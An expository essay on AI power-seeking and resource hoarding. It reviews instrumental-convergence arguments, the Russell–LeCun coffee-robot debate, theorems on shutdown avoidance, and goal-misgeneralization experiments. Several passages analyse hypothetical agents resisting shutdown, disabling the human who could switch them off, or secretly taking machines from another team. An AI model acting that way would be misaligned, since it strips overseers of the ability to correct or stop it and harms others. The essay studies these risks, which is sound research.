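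A low planning score doesn't establish a strong habit either. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) reports that people can know how a task works without choosing accordingly. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed simpler learning tasks with 594 participants and found that working memory combined with a slow, habit-like process explained their choices better than standard reward learning. The review *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling* finds three studies in which gamblers planned less than other people, but leaves open whether their habits are stronger.

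Even a perfect version of the two-step task would show only how people pursue money. A miser could play it entirely by planning.

### Five changes to a hoard

To find out why an agent wants a resource, the observer has to change what the resource is good for. In the table, both agents begin with 126 machine-hours and can return them at any time. One is a planner with no craving, and its demand forecast has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The other has a craving that 126 hours happens to satisfy.

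| Change | Planner holds | Agent with a craving holds | Why a planner might fail to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customers cancel the Thursday jobs | 0 | 126 | It expects them to change their minds |
| The standard deviation of demand halves to 10 | about 113 | 126 | It is using a margin it worked out earlier |
| The supplier guarantees machines on Thursday, without delay and at the same price | 0 until Thursday | 126 | It doubts the guarantee |
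| The agent's assignment now ends on Wednesday | 0 | 126 until Wednesday | It expects an extension |
| The machines stay on the account but can't run jobs | 0 of these, and 126 hours on working replacements | 126 | It hasn't noticed |

The change in uncertainty is especially informative because it leads to a specific numerical prediction. Many simple rules would make an agent return its machines after a cancellation, but few would make it return 13 hours when average demand has stayed the same.

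The result of the last change depends on what the agent craves. An agent that craves entries on its account will keep the dead machines, but one that craves working capacity will drop them, as Wolfe's chimpanzees lost interest in the brass slugs. So dropping the machines doesn't rule out a craving. Keeping them isn't conclusive either, because an agent may respond to a familiar appearance by mistake.

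### How a planner can look like a hoarder

An agent that has even slight doubt about a change may have reason to keep most of its hoard. Suppose the agent hears that the jobs are cancelled but thinks there is one chance in five that the customers will return with the same demand as before. A stock of 100 hours would then be enough with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is what the reserve rule requires. So the agent should keep 100 of its 126 hours. It should give them all up only if it thinks the chance that the customers will return is 10 per cent or less.

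Something similar may have happened in the shock experiment. The students' average confidence that the disconnected wrist was safe was about 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. Pressing a pedal takes almost no effort, so some of the remaining presses may have been sensible precautions. An observer therefore needs to find out whether the agent believes the change has happened, ideally by looking at another decision that depends on the same belief. If the forecasting agent has also stopped preparing the data for Thursday's jobs, it probably believes they were cancelled.

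Slow learning can look like a craving for a while. An agent that relies on stored values has to experience the change before it responds, and Andrade and Hackenberg's pigeons took a few sessions to stop earning worthless tokens. Repeating the measurement helps tell the two apart, because a learning agent's holdings should move towards the planner's, while a craving should keep them where they are. This doesn't work for a trained network whose parameters no longer change, because its outdated estimate of a resource's usefulness can last as long as a craving.

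A planner that follows a rule of thumb can be mistaken for an agent with a craving. It might once have calculated that it should hold 26 hours more than it expects to use, found that this worked well, and stopped recalculating. It will then go on holding 126 hours when the uncertainty halves, even though a smaller reserve would be enough. It still values the machines only as a means. Pointing out the waste could help an observer identify such an agent, because an agent that cares only about the jobs has a reason to correct the rule.

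A learned rule can also look like a plan. If customers often cancelled during training, reinforcement could have taught the agent to return its machines after every cancellation without considering Thursday at all. The best tests therefore use changes that the agent has never encountered but has enough information to understand.

### When an agent has both motives

An agent may both plan and have a craving, and a weak craving is easy to miss. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each unused hour and 9 for each missing hour, and the agent's craving makes every hour it holds worth an extra 0.5. The agent should then add hours until its stock covers demand with probability (9 + 0.5)/10, or 0.95, which means holding about 133 hours. An agent without a craving would hold the same amount if the penalty for each missing hour were 19.

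Cancelling the jobs doesn't distinguish these two agents, because both return everything. With no work to do, another hour costs 1 and satisfies a craving worth only 0.5, so even the agent with the craving gives its machines up. The test detects only cravings that are stronger than the cost of satisfying them. If the observer lowers that cost to 0.1, the agent with the craving keeps its machines, while the planner still returns them because they cost something and have no use. A good test therefore makes the resource useless and very cheap to keep, but not free, since a planner would have no reason to return a free resource.

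### Reasons given after the act

Asking an agent why it holds a resource is easier than running any of these experiments, but the agent may give an explanation it made up afterwards. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They tended to pick the pair on the far right and said they chose it for its quality. When the researchers asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all denied it. They may have believed their answers, because people often can't observe what caused their choice and give a plausible reason instead.

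Reports about habits have the same weakness. In one snack experiment, de Wit and colleagues asked people how automatic their pressing had felt. The three-day group was more likely to say that they had pressed without having to remember to, but their behaviour after devaluation was no more habitual. Such reports can still be useful. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues cite, people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room.

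Hoarding is especially easy to justify, because a hoarder can nearly always cite some future need. Both renting agents could point to the busy Thursday in the order book. It is more useful to treat the stated reason as a prediction. If an agent says it is holding machines for Thursday, the observer can cancel Thursday's jobs, make sure the agent knows, and see whether it returns the machines.

### Looking inside

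Studies of the brain can separate processes that produce the same behaviour. A person who keeps working for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or weak deliberate control, and the devaluation test can't distinguish the two. Damage to different parts of a rat's brain can impair one process while sparing the other. De Wit and colleagues cite a scanning study in which people with stronger connections between the caudate and part of the prefrontal cortex performed better after devaluation, while people with stronger connections between the posterior putamen and the premotor cortex performed worse.

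Brain activity doesn't always separate planning from stored values. Daw and colleagues found that prediction errors in the ventral striatum, an area closely linked to dopamine, reflected both, though they had expected only stored values. The signal reflected planning more in people whose choices relied more on it. A researcher who saw activity there could not conclude that a person was acting on stored value alone.

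Artificial networks are easier to examine because researchers can record and alter all their internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that moved through a grid towards a goal. It sometimes picked up a key even when there was no door to open, and its behaviour alone doesn't explain why. The researchers could recover a rough map of the grid from its internal activity, including the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as several of its planned moves. The plans for later moves were clearer before the model reasoned in writing about what to do. Afterwards, its activity mostly reflected the next move, so an observer who looked only then could underestimate how far ahead it had planned.

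A plan that can be read from a network may not control its behaviour. Bush and colleagues provided stronger evidence with the Sokoban program by showing that altering its internal plans changed its moves. Researchers could try the same with an agent that hoards machines, by suppressing the activity that represents Thursday's jobs and checking whether the agent stops renting. This would be like cancelling the jobs, but the result wouldn't depend on the agent believing the cancellation. Finding the right activity would be hard, because a plan to rent ten machines looks much the same whether the agent is renting them for Thursday or just to have them.

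## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and about which route?

Resources are useful for so many goals that one might expect an agent to gather them whatever it wants. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", including ones to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. By drives he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

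Omohundro's argument about AI "drives" is about foresight rather than craving. He expected advanced AI systems to behave roughly like rational economic agents, which want resources for what they can do with them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. Filing a tax return helps people with almost any goal by keeping them out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

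Bostrom called the underlying idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He combined this with a second thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, an AI system might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. Even if it didn't value its own survival, it would have reason to protect itself, because it couldn't count sand if it were destroyed. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be better at recognising such reasons. Intelligence doesn't give us a similar reason to expect a craving, because cravings depend on what training rewarded.

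### The argument about the coffee

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The two went together in our ancestors because intelligence helped primates gain social dominance and reproduce. But natural selection gave animals their survival instinct, and AI systems never went through it. LeCun and Zador added that female orangutans do not seek dominance, though orangutans are among the most intelligent animals.

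The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered them in an online discussion, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that disables the human. Suppose the coffee gives a reward of 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so the best policy is to press it, even though nobody has given the robot any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

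Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 2 per cent risk that someone else would stop the robot, pressing would be worth 0.98 and the robot should leave the human alone. Russell replied that this was a different problem from the one he had set. Russell's example refutes the claim that such behaviour requires a built-in drive. But it doesn't show how many real situations resemble it, which was Zador's point.

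One of LeCun's replies describes the difference between the two routes well. He said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its interest in preserving itself disappears and people can turn it off. The forecasting agent likewise returns its spare machines when customers cancel the Thursday jobs, whereas a robot that craved survival would still resist being turned off after delivering the coffee.

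LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than hardwired objectives do, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. Subgoals aren't always this weak in planners. In the coffee example, disabling the human is worth only 0.01 because the chance of being switched off is small. If that chance were 50 per cent, disabling the human would be worth half as much as the coffee. The reason orangutans don't try to dominate others may be that an animal that lives alone would gain little from it.

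LeCun also argued that the AI systems of the time learned in advance to serve an objective and then carried out their tasks without regard to it. An agent like that has no reason to disable anyone unless its training has already taught it to, so the coffee argument doesn't apply. LeCun's description of AI systems has become less accurate. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) points out that a language model can now be part of a larger system that takes an objective from a user, plans how to achieve it and revises the plan as it goes.

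The rest of the debate was mostly about whether developers would give a powerful machine a bad objective. LeCun thought they would have to be very stupid to leave out safeguards, and Russell answered that Facebook had chosen the wrong objective when it maximised clicks. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing such problems, while Russell was not. None of them could calculate how often seeking power would be the best policy.

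### How often is it best to keep options open?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this question using Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with later reward discounted by γ as in the token example. Turner and colleagues kept the states and actions fixed and asked which choices would be optimal as the rewards varied.

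Suppose an agent has one machine left and must either return it or keep it. If it returns the machine, it stays idle forever. If it keeps the machine, it spends one step holding it and then settles permanently into one of three jobs: billing, sales forecasts or image search. A reward function assigns a number to each of these states, and the number for being idle may be higher than the number for any job.

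Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power of a state = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best achievable value from the state − reward in the state)

The definition of power subtracts the reward in the current state because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The factor in front turns the remaining total into an average per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

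If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, keeping the machine gives the agent more power. An idle agent can only stay idle, so its power is the average reward of one state, 0.5. An agent with the machine can choose the best of three jobs, so its power is the average of the largest of three rewards, 0.75.

We can also ask how many reward functions make it optimal to keep the machine. If the agent hardly discounts the future, only the four possible end states matter. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward and three of them require the machine, so keeping it is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. (This matches the power of 0.75 only because the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.)

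The share is smaller for an impatient agent, because it gives more weight to the step it spends holding the machine. With these rewards, the share is 0.5 + γ/4, which is 0.7475 when γ is 0.99 and 0.625 when γ is 0.5. When γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state. Both choices are equally likely to lead to the better next state, so half of the reward functions favour each choice.

### The symmetry argument

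The proof doesn't require rewards to be evenly spread, or even random. Suppose a patient agent gets 9 for idling, 4 for billing, 2 for forecasts and 1 for image search. It should return the machine, but if we swap the rewards for idling and billing, it should keep the machine. A similar swap works for any reward function that favours idling, so at least as many of the possible arrangements favour keeping the machine as returning it.

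In this example, there are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the four end states. Idling gets the reward of 9 in 6 of these, and one of the jobs gets it in the other 18, so three quarters of the arrangements favour keeping the machine. Turner and colleagues prove that this kind of argument works when the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow the other, under certain conditions about how the agent can reach them.

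They apply this to shutdown, which models often represent as a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in several other states instead, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Their example is the video game Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. Being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities. A patient agent should therefore avoid dying immediately under most ways of scoring the game, even though few of them resemble the real one.

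However, Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which the action that leads to more power (0.75 against 0.67) is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Three rooms in a row can produce these numbers. The agent enters at room 1 or room 2, and can then stay where it is or move forwards, but never back. Room 1 gives access to all three rooms, so it has more power. But an agent that prefers room 2 or room 3 should enter at room 2, because starting in room 1 would waste a step. So a planner that knows what it needs may have no use for extra options.

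The theorems also don't establish how much an agent should gather. In the example, keeping the machine is valuable because it makes three jobs possible, but a second machine might add none. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their results give a planner that follows the reserve rule no reason to gather more than the 126 machine-hours the rule calls for.

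### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real agents are seldom optimal, and developers don't choose reward functions at random. Two extensions try to deal with these problems.

The first, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, 2022), drops the assumption of optimality. Turner and Tadepalli consider decision methods that range from optimal to random, including policies learned in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A method is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the rewards used in training, can redirect its choice. Suppose each setting that leads an agent to return its machine can be matched with three that lead it to keep the machine, and none of those three is matched with any other setting. Then at least three quarters of the settings lead the agent to keep the machine.

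This result covers agents that don't plan. A learner could try each of the four end states many times and then repeat whichever one gave the highest reward. It never makes a forecast, but rearranging the rewards before training changes which end state it learns to choose. For three quarters of the arrangements, it learns to keep the machine. An agent that picks an end state at random, without learning anything, also keeps the machine three times in four, so a statistical tendency to keep resources isn't necessarily a sign of wanting them.

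Krakovna and Kramar (2023) addressed the second problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns some goal in training, which may differ from the one its developers rewarded. The agent's behaviour in training rules out some goals but leaves others possible. For example, if the coin in a video game is always at the end of the level, an agent that always reaches it may have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar call the remaining goals the training-compatible goal set.

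Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. The rewards of these new states didn't affect its behaviour in training, so we can swap them and the goal will still be compatible with that behaviour. The agent gets the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. They prove that if the agent is patient enough and can keep revisiting *n* states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals, counted by such swaps, lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, this is at least 90 per cent.

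The actual share can be much higher. Suppose there is only one other state, the agent can stay there, and γ is 0.9. Staying is then worth ten times that state's reward, so the agent shuts down only if the shutdown reward is at least ten times as large. If both rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens about 5 per cent of the time, although the theorem guarantees only that it happens at most half the time.

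The result of this calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative. If every step carries a penalty, as when an agent pays for each hour of rented compute, continuing adds to the total penalty and the agent may do best to shut down immediately. They also assume that training picks at random from the compatible goals. This assumption is more doubtful, because training might strongly favour goals that treat new situations like familiar ones. They list both assumptions and call for research on how likely these are to hold.

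In their model, the agent's learned goal could be a craving. If an agent always held spare machines when it finished jobs in training, holding machines could be one of the goals compatible with its training. An agent with that goal would crave the machines, and it would also have reason to avoid shutdown, but only as a means to keep holding them.

### Resources that help with everything

Tarsney thinks the earlier theorems depend too much on the details of reinforcement learning, such as rewards that add up over time. He instead uses decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events occur, and each path ends in an outcome. The agent assigns each outcome a utility and maximises expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utilities at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment, and almost never makes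 the agent indifferent among all outcomes.

He then defines power by the lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. With few machines, the agent can give each one any probability from 0.2 to 0.5, as long as the three add up to 1. With more machines, the range is 0.1 to 0.7. If the agent's utilities for the outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, the extra machines raise its maximum expected utility from 0.65 to 0.8.

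Any other agent that prefers some outcomes to others also gains, because the extra machines let it move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney proves that a random agent will almost certainly choose the larger set when that set extends the smaller one in every direction like this. If the larger set only adds some lotteries to the smaller one, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set.

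He suggests that money, energy and compute can increase power in the stronger sense, though he admits that treating a resource as useful for every end is an idealisation. This idealisation also assumes that the resource is free. If machines cost money, some agents will do better without them.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached more sceptical conclusions in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that instrumental rationality makes agents with random desires favour some kinds of choices, such as those that leave less to chance or preserve their present desires. But he does not think these biases include a general tendency to seek power. He also argues that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial, such as defining it as the ability to pursue your ends effectively at no cost.

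Tarsney replies that even simple results can be informative. His theorem implies that an agent will take at least a small risk for a large enough increase in power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 if it does nothing, 0.99 if it gains great power, and 0 if it tries and fails. It should try if the chance of failure is below about 39 per cent. If it expects 0.95 from doing nothing, the chance of failure must be below about 4 per cent.

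The larger problem is that no definition of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict what agents with unknown goals will choose, as Tarsney proves. For example, suppose an agent faces two branches, each with the same ten possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent eliminate an outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

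| What the agent wants | Expected utility if it can eliminate one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid a single bad outcome (all others are worth 1) | 1 | 0.92 |
| To reach a single good outcome (all others are worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Which branch offers more useful power depends on what kind of goals the agent is likely to have. An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. Similarly, we may not know whether an agent would rather have more money or more compute until we know what it wants to do.

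This problem disappears as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In Tarsney's model, no situation is better than absolute power for any agent, and being able to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty is almost as good. He concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of obtaining such power. It may be much less useful for predicting the behaviour of agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing power is risky.

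Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't necessarily come at anyone else's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all give way if one of them asked for something else, so each has complete control over the order. But if they wanted different pizzas and refused to give way, one person's control would limit the others'. Similarly, renting spare machines hurts nobody when the supplier has plenty, but during a shortage, an agent that holds machines in reserve may cause another to miss a deadline.

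### Useful things that agents leave alone

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that fears of catastrophe depend on a third, much stronger claim, that agents will pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity.

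We can test the first part of this objection on the forecasting agent. Having a machine on Thursday saves it 40 on average, and keeping one from Monday costs 30, so it keeps the machine. Suppose it could instead secretly take one from another team for nothing. The machine would still save it 40, so the agent will take it if it counts the harm to the other team as 10, but not if it counts the harm as 100. Whether it pursues a useful resource therefore depends on everything it cares about, not just the goal that the resource would serve.

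Thorstad's objection does not refute the theorems. The reward function in Turner and colleagues' model, and the utility function in Tarsney's, are supposed to include everything the agent cares about, including any harm to others. If taking the machine is the only optimal action under the complete function, an optimal agent takes it. The objection applies when someone notices that power would help with one of an agent's goals and concludes that the agent will seek it. It has little force against ordinary resource-seeking, such as renting a machine at the market price, because that seldom conflicts with anything else the agent values. The objection becomes stronger as the way of getting a resource becomes more harmful.

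Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues mainly show that agents avoid shutdown, not that agents will try to disempower people. An agent that wanted to save whales would also have reason to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues go further only in their conjecture about accumulating resources, and Thorstad is right that they give little argument for it.

His most inventive objection is to how the theorems count states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents will go there. In the machine example, if an idle agent could choose among five screen colours, there would be five idle end states and three jobs, so five eighths of reward functions would favour returning the machine. Yet adding screen colours seems unlikely to make real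 agents more willing to give up their machines.

Thorstad considers this a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, we can easily make them safe by offering it. If they would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, we can infer little about whether they will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state. The second option is more plausible, and it shows that the three-quarters figure depends on how we divide the world into states.

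One could count only the differences that an agent is likely to care about, such as which job gets done, and ignore screen colours. But deciding which differences matter requires an assumption about the agent's goals, which the counting argument was meant to avoid. Tarsney's result about resources that help in every direction avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on counting outcomes, but it is difficult to find a real resource that meets that condition.

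Thorstad's last objection is that the rewards an agent might have had do not affect what it does. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would turn him into a robber, but his upbringing could not easily have produced the swapped values, so his honesty is not a matter of luck. Similarly, even if most arrangements of an AI system's values favour avoiding shutdown, that does not make training likely to produce one of them.

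This is correct, so we can't treat three quarters as the probability that a trained agent will keep its machine. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but note that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar's model is a partial answer to Thorstad, since in it training leaves the rewards of unfamiliar states open. Neither side can determine by counting reward functions whether a trained agent extends its values to those states sensibly or haphazardly, because that depends on how training works.

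Thorstad himself offers little evidence about this. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and whether it would collect keys in a game that rewarded only opening chests. It rejected both ideas and gave sensible reasons. Its answers show that it understood what was wrong with these plans, but they are weaker evidence of how it would act over a long task, because an agent's stated reasons can be a poor guide to its behaviour.

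### What the theorems imply about each route

The theorems by Turner and colleagues are about optimal policies, and agents that work very differently can follow the same policy. A proof that keeping a resource is optimal therefore doesn't show whether an agent keeps it because of a plan, a habit or a craving.

The results apply most directly to competent planners. A planner looks for the best action under its goals, so if keeping the machine is best, it will tend to find this out, even if nobody has rewarded it for keeping one. This is the forecasting route, and its limit, as LeCun pointed out, is that the agent's interest ends with the task. Readers of the theorems can miss this limit, because many of the theorems describe agents that collect reward forever and so never finish a task.

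To apply the results to trained agents, we also need to know what goals they learn. In 2022 Turner warned against assuming that an agent trained with a reward function will have that reward as its goal. So even if most reward functions make it optimal to keep the machine, it doesn't follow that most agents trained on them will conclude that they should keep it. Krakovna and Kramar cite this warning as a reason for studying learned goals separately from the training reward.

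The theorems bear on cravings only indirectly. If gathering resources is the best policy in many environments, it will probably earn reward in many training tasks. But the theorems are about how many possible reward functions favor gathering resources, and developers choose which tasks to train on. If every task comes with all the machines it needs, gathering more will earn no reward, however useful it would be elsewhere.

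An agent that is often rewarded for gathering resources may not learn to crave them. Suppose an agent trains on 100 equally important tasks, and keeping the machine is best in 75 of them. If the agent can't tell the tasks apart, it does best by always keeping the machine, so training favours a general tendency to keep it. If it can tell them apart, it does better by keeping the machine in those 75 tasks and returning it in the other 25, so training favours attention to what each task needs, which is closer to the forecasting route. Keeping the machine is best in the same proportion of tasks either way, so the theorems don't show which tendency the agent will learn.

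Tarsney briefly considers agents that like or dislike seeking power regardless of its results. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think it as likely to like seeking power as to dislike it. But we usually know something about what a trained agent was rewarded for. A liking for gathering machines is more likely than an aversion if gathering them often earned reward, and less likely if developers penalised unnecessary rentals.

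Retargeting also shows where cravings fall outside the theorems. Training can direct an agent towards machines or away from them, so Turner and Tadepalli's result can apply to training even if training produces a craving. After training, however, the craving persists even if machines stop being useful. A theorem about the best way to earn the owner's reward would predict that the agent in Marklund and colleagues' three-state model delivers its work, but the agent's craving can lead it to hold the machine forever.

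## Why do some trained agents keep collecting what they no longer need?

Researchers can study which goals agents learn by training small agents and watching what they do. Counting possible reward functions can't show which goals an agent will learn. One useful test is Keys and Chests, a game Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. It gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

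In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on randomly generated mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. This earned nothing extra and delayed the reward for the chest. Occasionally the agent headed for the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving chests unopened.

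This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. The agent was still capable, since it could find its way through mazes it had never seen. The researchers had also rewarded what they wanted, which was opening chests, and the agent did worse by that measure because it gathered so many keys.

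### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found something similar with a resource that protects the agent. Their game, Monster Gridworld, starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14-by-14 board. The agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. If it is holding a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

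Shah and colleagues trained agents on games of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on games of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, but later in the game trained agents have often destroyed them all. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields when no monsters were left, and ate fewer apples than those trained on 200. The agents trained on 100 steps had seen boards without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

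The agents from the short games still ate some apples, so the effect was partial. A forecast might also explain some of the effect. An agent that has never seen a long stretch without monsters could reasonably keep shields in case they return, much as the forecasting agent keeps some machines when it doubts a cancellation.

Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce this kind of failure. The examples show that it can happen, but they are little help in estimating how often it happens in ordinary training.

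### Why training allowed it

Suppose a training maze has four keys and eight chests, and a test maze has the reverse.

| | Training maze | Test maze |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 4 | 8 |
| Chests | 8 | 4 |
| Most chests the agent can open | 4 | 4 |
| Keys it needs for that | 4 | 4 |
| Keys it collects if it gathers them all | 4 | 8 |

In the training maze, each key opens one more chest, and there is always a chest left to open. An agent there needs every key, so one that gathers them all and opens chests along the way will do about as well as one that gathers only the keys it needs. Because their results are so similar, training based on results does almost nothing to correct the habit of gathering every key.

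Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that work in new places, and some other goal must match the intended one in training but differ from it later. Almost every realistic task meets both conditions, so they don't predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn a substitute goal more readily if the goal depends on simpler features or if progress towards it comes more often. In the maze, the agent had to find a key before opening each chest, so keys gave earlier signs of success. Keys were also scarce in training and chests plentiful, so the agent's score depended mostly on how well it found keys.

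*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that ease of learning matters. The researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually sat on a dish. In the test mazes the cheese and the dish were apart, and reaching either one ended the game. The network received the position of each object as a grid of zeros and ones. When the dish had one grid, like the cheese, ordinary training was fairly good at teaching the mouse to go for the cheese, even if few training mazes separated the two. When the researchers repeated the dish's position in several identical grids, the same training was much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish. The reward was the same in both cases, and the only difference was how easily the network could detect the dish.

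How often the two goals separate in training also matters. In the coin game described earlier, Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to run to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers put the coin somewhere random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much better at going for it.

### How rare is too rare?

A level of a game is telling if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly in it and still lose reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that ordinary training can fail to rule out the wrong goal when telling levels are too rare. Ordinary training here means trying to maximise the average return over a fixed mix of levels, with returns on a scale from 0 to 1. Since real training is never perfect, it stops within a small margin of the best possible average. If the share of telling levels is no larger than that margin, some policy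 that fully pursues the wrong goal will score within it, because even earning nothing in the telling levels lowers the average by at most their share.

Suppose 2 per cent of training levels are telling, and an agent that gathers every key earns 0.6 in them when it could earn 1. Its average loss is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average may well stop at this agent. If 90 per cent of levels are telling once the agent is in use, the same policy loses an average of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The theorem shows only that a good average score doesn't rule out such an agent, not that training will produce one.

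Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for minimax regret instead. Regret is the difference between the best return any agent could get in a level and the return this agent gets:

regret = best possible return in the level − agent's return in the level

An adversary (a second program) replaces the fixed mix by choosing the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent learns to make this worst-case regret as small as possible. An adversary facing the key-gatherer would choose only telling levels, which would raise the agent's regret from 0.008 to 0.4. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest possible, its average return is also within 0.02 of the best on any mix of the available levels.

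If the adversary looks only for levels where the agent earns little, it will find impossible ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze with cheese, usually about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. Regret is zero on an impossible level, because no agent could have done better there.

The experiments compared ordinary and regret-based training on a custom version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and telling levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of telling levels in the training mix ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with separate runs at zero and 100 per cent. Ordinary training produced agents that collected too many keys until telling levels made up about 10 per cent of the mix. The best regret-based method avoided this problem at every share above zero,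 including 1 in 100,000. Its adversary kept the telling levels it found and made altered copies of them, so the agent saw such levels far more often than they occurred in the mix.

To calculate regret, that method needed the best possible return in each level, which few real projects would know. It found this by checking 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests. The researchers also tried a more practical estimate, the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level, but with it the same adversary did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom gets a high return by luck in a maze with only three chests, so the estimate made regret look too small in these revealing levels, and the adversary passed over them.

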